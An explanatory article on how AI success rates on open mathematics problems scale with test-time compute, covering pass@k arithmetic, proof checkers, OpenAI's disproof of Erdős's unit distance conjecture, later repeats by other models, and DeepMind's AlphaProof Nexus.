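# AI pass rates on open mathematics problems, how they rise with test-time compute, and what they imply for AI timelines

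## Pass rates, test-time compute and timelines: the basic ideas

An open problem is a mathematical question with no known complete solution when a model attempts it. Most research on how AI systems improve with extra computation has used problems with an answer key, such as school word problems, competition questions and programming exercises. Since May 2026, developers and independent evaluators have also published success rates on open problems, and some have measured how those rates change with the amount of computation the model may use. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation.

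If a model solves an open problem, and its success rate rises as it gets more computation, what does that imply about when more capable AI will arrive?

An AI timeline is a probability forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that this happens before 2030 and a 60% chance that it happens before 2035. Two forecasters who give different dates may have different levels in mind. For example, one may mean a system that can do a job at any price, while the other means one that does it for less than a human salary.

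Pass rates are measured on existing models at a particular cost, while timelines mostly concern models that do not exist yet. A chart of pass rate against test-time compute shows how success changes with spending rather than time, so predicting a date from it requires further assumptions about how fast budgets will grow and how much better the next model will be at the same budget.

### What evaluators count

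Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer a problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Evaluators measure it in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), dollars or hours. An attempt is one independent run of a model on one problem, which ends when the model succeeds or reaches a limit on test-time compute, called the budget per attempt. The model usually runs in a harness, which is the set of tools, instructions and control loop that engineers have built for it, so a success rate reflects both the model and the harness.

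"Pass rate" can mean either the share of attempts that succeed on one problem or the share of problems in a set that a model solves. Solving 2% of a set is quite different from solving one particular problem on 2% of attempts, as the arithmetic below shows. To resolve a conjecture is to prove or disprove it. The cost per resolution is the total money spent, including on failures, divided by the number of problems solved.

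### One longer attempt or more attempts

A developer with more compute for a problem can let one attempt run longer or start more attempts. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, call these sequential computation, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and parallel computation, in which the attempts run independently. They expected sequential computation to scale better because a model can build on intermediate results. They used a crude method to lengthen an attempt. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software suppressed the stop and added the word "Wait". On the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to 57%. The gain flattened out at six extensions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. The model is small and the figures are old, but no formula gives the length at which an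 attempt stops being worth extending, so evaluators have to measure it for each model and each kind of problem.

Let p be the probability that an attempt with a given compute budget succeeds. Two independent attempts with that budget produce at least one success with probability 2p − p². A single attempt with twice the budget uses the same total compute, so it is the better choice only if its success probability is higher than 2p − p². On a hard problem p is small and p² is negligible, so the longer attempt is better only if doubling the budget more than doubles the chance of success. If p is 2%, for example, the longer attempt must succeed more than 3.96% of the time.

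### The arithmetic of independent attempts

For any number of attempts the reasoning is the same. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, which researchers write as pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At a pass rate of p = 2%, it takes 35 independent attempts to get a better than even chance of at least one solution, and 149 to get a 95% chance.

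The expected cost of a solution depends on m, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the search starts over. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost of a solution is c/p. For example, if an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 2% of the time, a solution costs $1,000 on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *Cost-of-Pass* to compare models by price, and point out that it becomes infinite when p = 0. Capping the number of attempts does not change the ratio, provided that work stops at the first success, because the cap reduces expected spending and the expected number of solutions in the same proportion.

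Both formulas require fresh attempts with a constant p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this excludes any method in which a later attempt uses an earlier one, such as repairing a program after reading its error messages. If a harness carries notes from one run into the next, it makes sense to treat the whole chain as a single long attempt.

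In practice nobody knows p, and estimating it has a small trap. Say that one attempt in ten succeeded and the evaluator wants pass@5. Putting the observed 10% into the formula gives 41%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021)

 shows that this shortcut gives consistently low results. The unbiased estimate is the chance that five attempts picked at random from the ten include the successful one, which is exactly 50%. It works only for k up to the number of attempts actually made.

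### Two sets with the same pass rate

In set A, a hypothetical set of 100 open problems, every problem has p = 2%. In set B, also 100 open problems, the model always solves 2 and never solves the other 98. With one attempt per problem, the expected score is 2% for both sets, so an evaluator couldn't tell them apart from that score. The table gives the expected results as the number of attempts grows, where work on each problem stops at the first success and c is the cost of one attempt.

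| Attempts allowed per problem | Set A: share solved | Set A: cost per resolution | Set B: share solved | Set B: cost per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50c | 2% | 50c |
| 10 | 18% | 50c | 2% | 491c |
| 50 | 64% | 50c | 2% | 2,451c |
| 200 | 98% | 50c | 2% | 9,801c |

In set A, spending more on compute yields more theorems at a steady cost per theorem, but in set B, rounds after the first prove nothing new. Predicting the gain from more compute therefore requires knowing how the successes are spread over the problems, not just the average pass rate.

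Real sets lie between these extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. The model's average success rate is 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of the set. The measured rates for the individual problems give 61% instead, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Switching models would not have helped much, since a second model, Gemma-7B, tended to get stuck on the same problems.

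A model that almost never solves a problem may still solve it given enough attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the source of the data, reports 10,000 attempts on each of 128 problems. At least one attempt reached the right answer on 126 of them (98.44%). This makes repeated failure on an open problem hard to interpret. After 50 attempts, about 36 problems in set A are still unsolved, and each has the same record of 50 failures as a hopeless problem in set B.

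Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, with n attempts per problem, an evaluator can determine a set's pass@k for k up to n but, outside some special cases, not for larger k, however many problems they test. Sets A and B illustrate the case n = 1, where the evaluator sees only the average p. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish them, because in B the model would solve the same two problems again, while in A it has a 1 in 2,500 chance of solving any given problem twice.

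Singh and Singh used the 10,000-attempt data to calculate how precisely an evaluator could estimate, from 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, the estimate was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty on the MATH problems fell to about 3%. So a developer who makes one attempt on each of several thousand open problems gets a precise average pass rate but learns very little about how many would remain unsolved after a thousand attempts each.

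### Why a mixed set gives a smooth curve

Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose smoothly as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, they could model the logarithm of coverage as a power law in the number of attempts, though the fit was visibly poor in places, most of all on formal proofs.

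Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling. On a single problem, the chance of having no solution is multiplied by 1 − p with every attempt, so it falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. They found this exponential pattern on each problem they checked, and the power law only in the average across problems.

The reason is that the problems differ in difficulty. After k attempts the model has solved nearly all problems with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it, so what remains is roughly the share of problems with p under 1/k. Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share still unsolved is then

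∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

which is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. This is a power law for large k, although no problem in the set follows one.

Hard problem sets have more problems with pass rates near zero. If the density of problems at small pass rates p behaves like C·p^(b−1), for positive constants C and b, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this by substituting z = pk. The term (1 − p)^k becomes (1 − z/k)^k, which is close to e^(−z) for large k, and a factor of k^(−b) comes out of the integral. With b = 0.3, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this kind of crowding of pass rates near zero.

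A smooth curve over a set of problems thus reflects their mix of difficulties, and is not evidence that any particular problem is getting closer to being solved. Whether the curve will continue depends on the problems that no attempt has solved yet, and there is the least data about those. Kazdan and colleagues warn that a line fitted at small k can follow a component that soon fades and miss the slower one that dominates later. They recommend fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for p, to the success counts. Singh and Singh object that the resulting forecast is only as good as the assumed family. On a set of grade-school problems, under one way of treating problems with very few successes, the forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

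For open problems, p may also be zero, or effectively zero, for a sizeable part of the set. The curve then has a ceiling that can't be seen in its early points. Brown and colleagues found something similar with Pythia, an older family of models, which solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

### The logarithmic cost axis

Charts of pass rate against computation usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so the step from $1 to $10 is as wide as the step from $1,000 to $10,000. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that a straight rising line on such a chart means each further percentage point multiplies the cost by the same factor. The argument that this kind of scaling is expensive starts from this fact.

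A logarithmic axis can also make a constant chance of success look like a sudden improvement. Every attempt at a problem in set A has the same 2% chance of success. On an ordinary axis the curve is therefore steepest at the start and then flattens: the first attempt adds 2 percentage points and the fiftieth adds 0.74. On a logarithmic axis the same numbers form an S, which rises slowly to about 10% over the first five attempts, reaches 87% by the hundredth and then levels off. A reader could easily mistake the steep middle for the point at which the model begins to understand the problems.

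Benchmark curves often look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, whether the extra computation goes into longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Forethought therefore doubted that anyone could tell how much OpenAI's reasoning model o1 improved on brute force from the chart published with it.

Horizontal distance on these charts is more informative. Brown and colleagues found that models from one family produced S-curves with similar slopes at different horizontal positions. The horizontal gap between two such curves shows how many times more compute the weaker model needs to get the same result as the stronger one. This allows a fair comparison between using a new model and giving the old one more compute, but only if somebody has tested both over overlapping ranges of compute.

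### Checkers

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that someone can recognise a success. On a benchmark, the evaluator compares each answer with an answer key, but an open problem has no key and needs another kind of checker.

Expert referees can judge any argument written in ordinary mathematical prose. For the unit distance result, OpenAI turned to outside mathematicians. Nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, published a shorter version of the proof, which they describe as "human-verified", in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. But referees are slow. Even if work on each problem stopped at the first success, allowing fifty attempts per problem on set A would send them about 3,200 manuscripts, of which only about 64 would be correct.

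Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks a formally written proof step by step. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as oracles, because a proof that passes is certain to be correct. A checker that sometimes rejects correct proofs is less of a problem than one that accepts wrong ones, since the model can try again. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture that mathematicians care about. Somebody has to translate the conjecture first, and if the translation is wrong, Lean can certify a proof of a different statement.

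For some conjectures, a much simpler program can check a refutation. If a conjecture rules out a certain kind of object, one example refutes it, and a few lines of code may be enough to test the example. But this method can't prove the conjecture, however many candidates fail the test.

Without a reliable checker, a right answer among k attempts may go unnoticed. Brown and colleagues found that as the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of MATH problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they had to choose one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best improvement in the share answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting cannot pick out a right answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts, and on open problems right answers may well be rarer than that.

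A checker that sometimes accepts wrong proofs limits how often an accepted proof is right. Suppose it accepts every right proof and 2% of the wrong ones. On a problem with p = 2%, 10,000 attempts yield 200 right proofs and 196 wrong ones that the checker accepts, so an accepted proof is right about half the time. At p = 0.1%, it accepts 10 right proofs and about 200 wrong ones, so an accepted proof is right only about 5% of the time. More attempts don't change these proportions. Stroebl and colleagues found such a limit for programs checked by incomplete tests, and Iyengar derives a general formula for it. Using several AI judges instead of one doesn't reliably solve the problem, because their errors overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

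## The unit distance conjecture: OpenAI's curve and later repeats by released models

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Nine points in a row, each 1 away from the next, form 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing has 12. In general, a row of n points has n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid has about 2n.

Erdős noticed that a finer grid can produce more pairs at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/5, a point well inside the grid is at distance 1 from 12 others, four along the grid lines and eight on diagonals (because 3² + 4² = 5²). With a spacing of 1/√65 the number is 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But a finer grid with the same number of points covers a smaller area, so more of these positions fall outside it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the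 example of a 16-by-16 grid, where a spacing of 1/√65 produces 912 pairs and 1/5 produces 976. With a well-chosen spacing for each n, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. Because C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, the number of pairs grows faster than n but slower than n raised to any fixed power greater than 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that tends to zero as n grows. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), so the maximum could have been much larger than he thought, but most experts believed him. According to Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, one reason was a recent theorem of Alon, Bucić and Sauermann, which gives a similar bound for typical ways of measuring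 distance other than the ordinary one.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, n points can be arranged with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. It gave no value for δ. Alon and colleagues checked and shortened the proof, and one choice of parameters in their paper gives a δ of about 6 × 10^(−38). Will Sawin, one of those colleagues, then raised δ to 0.014. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of bounds, lists later improvements up to about 0.036, some found with help from ChatGPT and all marked as unverified. Logical Intelligence also claims, in *Aleph Prover*, to have formalised the disproof in Lean.

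These exponents are small. With δ = 0.014, the average number of partners per point grows like n^0.014, so multiplying that average by ten takes about 10^71 times as many points. The upper bound is still n^(4/3), and nobody knows the true growth rate.

### How the construction works

Each point in the plane can be written as a complex number a + bi, and two points are at distance 1 when their difference has absolute value 1. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole, divided by a common factor. He kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes to produce differences of absolute value 1. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of larger number systems, called algebraic number fields, of increasing degree. A field of degree 2f in this sequence corresponds to a regular grid in a space of f complex dimensions. Some differences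 between grid points have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. The construction takes all the grid points in a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives a point in the plane. Any two grid points that differ by one of these differences become two points at distance exactly 1.

The number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially with f, with roughly at most A^f points in the region and at least B^f pairs, for constants A and B. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A. This power is greater than 1 and doesn't shrink as f grows, which contradicts the conjecture. To get B above A, the model needed fields with many special steps whose grids do not become too sparse. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich supplies them through infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of fields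 with the right properties. Mathematicians had already used such towers in high-dimensional problems, to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, but hardly anyone expected them to help with points in a plane.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. It tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and in this case got a proof. Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "One shot" describes only how this proof was produced, not how many other attempts at the problem failed or how many other problems the model tried without success. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, makes a related complaint in her remarks, that published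 successes leave out the times when an AI claimed a proof and was wrong. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI first checked the proof, then measured how the success rate varied with test-time compute and published the results as a chart. According to Understanding AI's reading of the chart, the internal model solves the problem only about half the time, even at the largest token budget.

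OpenAI's text leaves out most of what a reader would need in order to use the chart. It does not state:

- the success rates as numbers, or the largest budget in tokens or dollars;
- how many attempts lie behind each point;
- which models OpenAI tested, and with what prompt and tools;
- whether a budget was a hard limit or a setting that makes the model think for longer;
- who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded;
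- where on the curve the original attempt belongs.

The uncertainty in a figure like "about half" depends on the number of attempts. If 5 of 10 attempts succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, it runs from 40% to 60%. The curve also depends on grading, because somebody had to judge every proof behind it, and a lenient grader would raise the whole curve. A grader who has a verified proof can look for the same construction in other attempts, but would still need to read a different argument carefully.

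Even so, the chart is evidence against the original proof being a fluke that would not recur in a thousand attempts. If the model really does solve the problem in roughly half of its attempts at the largest budget, success at that budget does not require rare luck. The original proof may still have been lucky if it was produced with a smaller budget.

### A problem chosen because a model had solved it

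OpenAI measured the pass rate on this problem because the model had already solved it. Problems with high pass rates are more likely to get solved, so this one is unrepresentative of the collection it came from. The estimate for this problem is still unbiased as long as OpenAI used fresh attempts and did not count the original success.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model's pass rate is 50% on one of 100 open problems, 1% on 50 others, and zero on the remaining 49, for an average of 1%. If the model attempts each problem once, the expected number of solutions is one, with half coming from the easy problem and half from the 50 hard ones. An evaluator who then makes fresh attempts at a solved problem will find a pass rate of 50% about half the time and 1% the other half. That averages 25.5%, more than 25 times the average for the collection.

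So a pass rate of one half on the unit distance problem is compatible with a very low rate on the other problems that OpenAI tried. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) gives a rough estimate that a different model, GPT-5.5-Pro, solves 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. He thinks the rate is low mostly because the model can solve only a small share of the problems, rather than because it has a small chance on every problem, but he adds that more experiments are needed to tell.

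The slope of the curve has the same limitation. If the model could not solve a problem at any tested budget, the curve would be flat at zero, and nobody would have published it. The chart therefore shows that extra compute helped on a problem the model could solve, but not how many more problems extra compute would make solvable.

### Longer reasoning against repeated attempts

Rybin describes OpenAI's chart as showing how the success rate changes as the number of reasoning tokens doubles. He compares it with a curve for repeated sampling, which uses the extra compute for more attempts of the original length, and observes that longer reasoning did better.

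At a pass rate of 10%, for example, doubling the budget has to raise the rate above 19% to beat a second attempt at the original budget. The table starts from the chart's 50% pass rate at the largest budget and shows what the rate would be at smaller budgets if one long attempt were exactly as likely to solve the problem as several short ones with the same total compute.

| Budget per attempt, as a share of the largest | Pass rate if one long attempt only matches repeated short ones |
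|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 29% |
| 1/4 | 16% |
| 1/8 | 8% |
| 1/16 | 4% |

If the measured rates at the smaller budgets are below these values, the curve rises more steeply than repeated attempts would produce, and Rybin is right. The difference must be large to be convincing. For example, with 20 attempts at each budget, 2 successes at one budget and 5 at twice that budget would seem to favor longer reasoning but could easily be chance.

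His observation has some support from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on reasoning models. In the slides for a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs* (2026), Brown calls repeated sampling less compute-efficient than a long chain of thought, but faster because the attempts can run at the same time. He was speaking of such methods in general.

Longer reasoning may do better here because the model learns from its dead ends, but a much simpler mechanism would give the same result. Arul Shankar, who read the edited chain of thought, reports in his remarks for Alon and colleagues that the model went through a wide range of ideas quite quickly and, once it reached the crucial one, worked methodically towards the proof. Suppose the model finds the crucial idea at random, with the same small chance in every thousand tokens, and then needs a fixed number of tokens, S, to work out the proof. An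 attempt limited to 2S tokens has S for the search, while one limited to 4S has 3S. If the shorter attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the longer one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Two shorter attempts also use up to 4S tokens, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 19%, because each has to reserve S tokens for the proof.

In this example, longer reasoning beats separate attempts even though the model learns nothing from failed ideas. The advantage shrinks as budgets grow. At a budget of 20S, an attempt uses 19S for the search. Doubling the budget gives it 39S, barely more than the 38S that two separate attempts would get. Testing whether the model builds on its failures would require checking whether the advantage persists at budgets much larger than the length of a proof.

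### What the solution cost

Rybin also estimated the cost of the original solution. OpenAI released about 120 pages of summarised chain of thought. He assumed the full version was 20 times as long, or 2,400 pages, and put this at no more than 1 to 2 million tokens. The highest raw cost of running a model that he knew of was $50 per million tokens, which gave an upper limit of $100. At the $270 per million tokens he gives for GPT-5.5-Pro, the upper limit would be $540.

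The factor of 20 is a guess, and the cost estimate is proportional to it. If the summary actually compressed the reasoning by a factor of 100, the same method would give $500. The price is also uncertain, since OpenAI has not said what its internal model costs to run. A low cost is consistent with Noam Brown's account in the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), where he said the model had found the disproof on a "dirt cheap" budget but gave no figure.

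But $100 would be the price of one successful attempt. With failures included, a solution at $100 an attempt costs $200 on average if half the attempts succeed and $1,000 if a tenth do. Brown's remark suggests that the original attempt used much less than the largest budget, and the pass rate at that lower budget was presumably below one half. Attempts at the other problems in the collection also cost money. If OpenAI had made one $100 attempt at each of 300 problems and solved only this one, the cost per resolution would have been $30,000. OpenAI has published neither number. These sums also exclude the time mathematicians spent checking the proof.

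### Why mathematicians had missed it

When Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, first heard of the result on a video call, he mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof, which he says "came as a big relief". In his remarks for Alon and colleagues, he explains that a proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and eventually getting lucky. He adds that he did not know that this had happened. He also says that if a human had submitted the paper to *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it without hesitation.

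Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, was also a little less surprised once he heard that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. He writes that finding it would have required a good mathematician to spend a lot of time on the conjecture, try seriously to disprove it even though Erdős believed it, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that the necessary fields exist. Few people met all of these conditions. Bloom thinks the disproof has taught mathematicians mainly that number theory is more useful in discrete geometry than they suspected. But it didn't produce the new geometric tools that a proof would probably have needed.

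Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist in Toronto, came close to meeting Bloom's conditions. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. It involves many choices, such as the sizes of the primes and the region, and it is hard to keep any intuition for how they interact. A few trial calculations would not have encouraged anyone either. According to Sawin, repeating Erdős's argument with any other single field of the appropriate kind in place of the Gaussian integers gives the same bound. Nothing in that calculation suggests that a sequence of fields would do better.

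Tsimerman thinks the model succeeded because AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without being overwhelmed, although he says that this is not yet robustly true. He also warns that a finished proof always looks obvious afterwards, which is a fair objection to the more deflationary comments. Still, he and Bloom agree that the ingredients existed and that the obstacle was the amount of unpromising work needed to combine them. One would expect the success rate on such a problem to rise with test-time compute, and would expect this less on a problem that requires an idea found nowhere in the literature.

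Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something. He thinks well-known problems with short, clever solutions have historically been rare. He guesses that more of them are out there than anyone thought, but nobody has good evidence either way. Litt also calls this the first result by an autonomous AI that he finds exciting in itself.

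Gowers suggests measuring this kind of difficulty by imagining an expert who can reconstruct the proof in time t from a sequence of hints, written as compactly as possible in k bits. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2^k possible sequences, so the difficulty of finding the proof would be something like 2^k + t. The first hint for the unit distance problem would be "look for a counterexample". It takes one bit to choose between proving and disproving, but the hint carries more information for someone who believes the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. In information theory, for example, a message that the receiver thought only 2% likely carries log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

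From there, Gowers thinks, an expert would move quite naturally from Erdős's grid to other number fields. Sawin suggested that a further hint, to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size, would help a lot but probably not suffice. Gowers suspects that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short, and much shorter than the one that would have led an expert to Guth and Katz's solution of Erdős's closely related distinct distances problem. He doesn't find this very reassuring, and expects AI to soon solve many problems whose solutions are harder to explain away.

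Gowers's measure also gives a rough way to convert hints into computation. If a model has to search blindly for the information in a hint, each bit of that information doubles the search. Later reproductions of the result may therefore need less computation if the model is given a hint.

### Repeats after the announcement

Understanding AI reports that soon after OpenAI's announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. GPT-5.5 was already generally available. On No Priors, Brown described one way people steered it. They asked the model to list possible approaches, picked one that looked promising, and told the model to explore it further, repeating this until it reached the disproof.

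Brown concluded that a general-purpose scaffold, one not written for this problem, could do the same without the person. It would have GPT-5.5 list strategies and then investigate each one. He guessed that this would cost between $1,000 and $100,000, and he expects the price to fall with each new model. He said that somebody could have disproved the conjecture this way before OpenAI did, but he did not claim that anyone had tried.

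The range is so wide because each extra choice of approach multiplies the number of branches. If the model lists ten approaches each time and a person picks the right one three times in a row, a program that has to follow all of them would have up to 1,000 branches. A fourth choice raises that to 10,000. Rybin estimated the cost of a comparable general pipeline for GPT-5.5 but did not apply it to this problem. His estimate assumes 60,000 tokens of reasoning, ten copies in parallel, ten rounds of generating and checking, and ten suggested directions. He gives the total as $360, but the factors he lists multiply to $3,600, which is within Brown's range.

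*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a repeat with less human steering. The researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in a multi-agent harness without internet access. The harness carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next over 15 rounds of exploration, so the whole run counts as one long attempt. The run produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution, aiming at a bound of the same form with an explicit exponent. The researchers do not describe the draft as a checked proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already in use in May, so it had probably not seen the solution in training.

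Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas wrote that the company's model Claude Mythos had solved the problem too, with a "cute, simple proof", according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. In Anthropic's harness, separate instances of the model first worked on the problem in isolation. One instance then summarised their approaches for further instances, which again worked independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, and Litt called the result "a bit worse". Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well.

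"A bit worse" may mean that the proof gives a weaker bound. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, wrote a weaker, one-page disproof that fits The Decoder's description. This connection is an inference, as neither The Decoder nor Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, which documents the proof, makes it. Alpöge's proof addresses the conjecture in its original form, where Erdős proposed the upper bound n^(1 + C/log log n) with a fixed constant C, and shows that no constant is large enough. The extra term in the exponent could still shrink to zero, only more slowly than Erdős thought, so the proof does not refute the bound n^(1+o(1)), whereas OpenAI's result refutes both forms.

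Alpöge's version has an unusually strong check. On 11 June, a group of AI systems from three companies formalised it in Lean within one working day, and a separate program confirmed that the Lean code proves exactly the stated theorem. The weaker theorem is therefore secure, regardless of which person or AI system first found the argument.

### Was the ability already there?

Douglas took the Mythos result as a sign of "serious overhang", meaning discoveries that existing models could make if anyone asked them to. Brown said much the same about GPT-5.5. They are right in a narrow sense. A model that writes a correct disproof after a small hint has the number theory and the ability to carry out a long argument, and it had both before 20 May.

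But everyone who repeated the result already knew that the conjecture was false, that an AI could refute it, and that money spent on this problem would not be wasted. People who had read the announcement also knew that the answer lay in algebraic number theory. Any of this can enter a run through the prompt, or through a person who picks a promising approach from a list. By Gowers's measure, even a few bits of such help could cut the compute needed by a large factor. The original model had no such help. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's researchers asked it whether Erdős was right, and Shankar noticed that most of its reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. Choosing to look for one was an important part of the discovery, and a repeat in which the prompt asks for a disproof doesn't test whether a model would make that choice.

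Wood makes the same point about people. She believes the nine experts would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time on it as they did reading and thinking about the model's proof. If she is right, mathematicians, like GPT-5.5, already had the ability to find one. Nobody had a reason to assemble that group or have it work on this question. Reports of successful repeats also tend to omit failures, and the accounts of the GPT-5.5 and Mythos repeats don't include the number of failed attempts, so they give no pass rate to compare with OpenAI's curve.

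A fair test would run an older model on a whole list of open problems, with a general scaffold and no hints, and count the total cost. Going by Brown's guess, 500 problems would cost between $500,000 and $50 million, and the model might not solve any of them. But a shorter list would have been enough. Bloom had published his "Top 10 Erdős Problems", which included the unit distance problem, on 16 April, five weeks before the announcement. Running the scaffold on those ten would have cost between $10,000 and $1 million, which a large AI company could easily have afforded.

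## AlphaProof Nexus and h1: longer attempts against repeated attempts

Google DeepMind had already run a similar test on a much longer list. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean. The paper is dated 21 May, one day after OpenAI's announcement. The system attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Formal Conjectures, an open collection of conjectures translated into Lean, and resolved nine. Lean checked the proofs, so people only had to confirm that the nine formal statements matched the original questions.

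### The basic agent and the full agent

AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file that states the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In the basic agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, edits this file. Lean compiles the file after each round of edits and returns any error messages to the model. One session of these edits is called an episode. If placeholders remain at the end of an episode, the model adds a comment with lessons from that episode, and the next episode starts from the annotated file. Several copies can run side by side without sharing anything, and all of them stop as soon as one finds a proof.

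The full agent has two additions. It can call AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained to prove competition problems in Lean, to fill in small gaps. Its copies also share a database of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks these proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the program converts the rankings into ratings like those of chess players. New episodes mostly start from highly rated proofs, with some preference for those the copies have rarely tried.

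DeepMind ran the full agent on the 353 statements, with a limit of 3,000 episodes per statement. It succeeded on nine, a pass rate of 2.5%. In Epoch AI's benchmark paper *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count the successes more strictly. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of these unambiguously resolved (numbers 26, 125, 152 and 846). For problem 12 the agent settled two of three parts, for problem 138 only a variant, and for problem 741 the answer depends on what "density" means. They also point out that the 353 statements were the ones that contributors had formalised, including parts and variants of the same problem, so nobody had selected them for mathematical interest.

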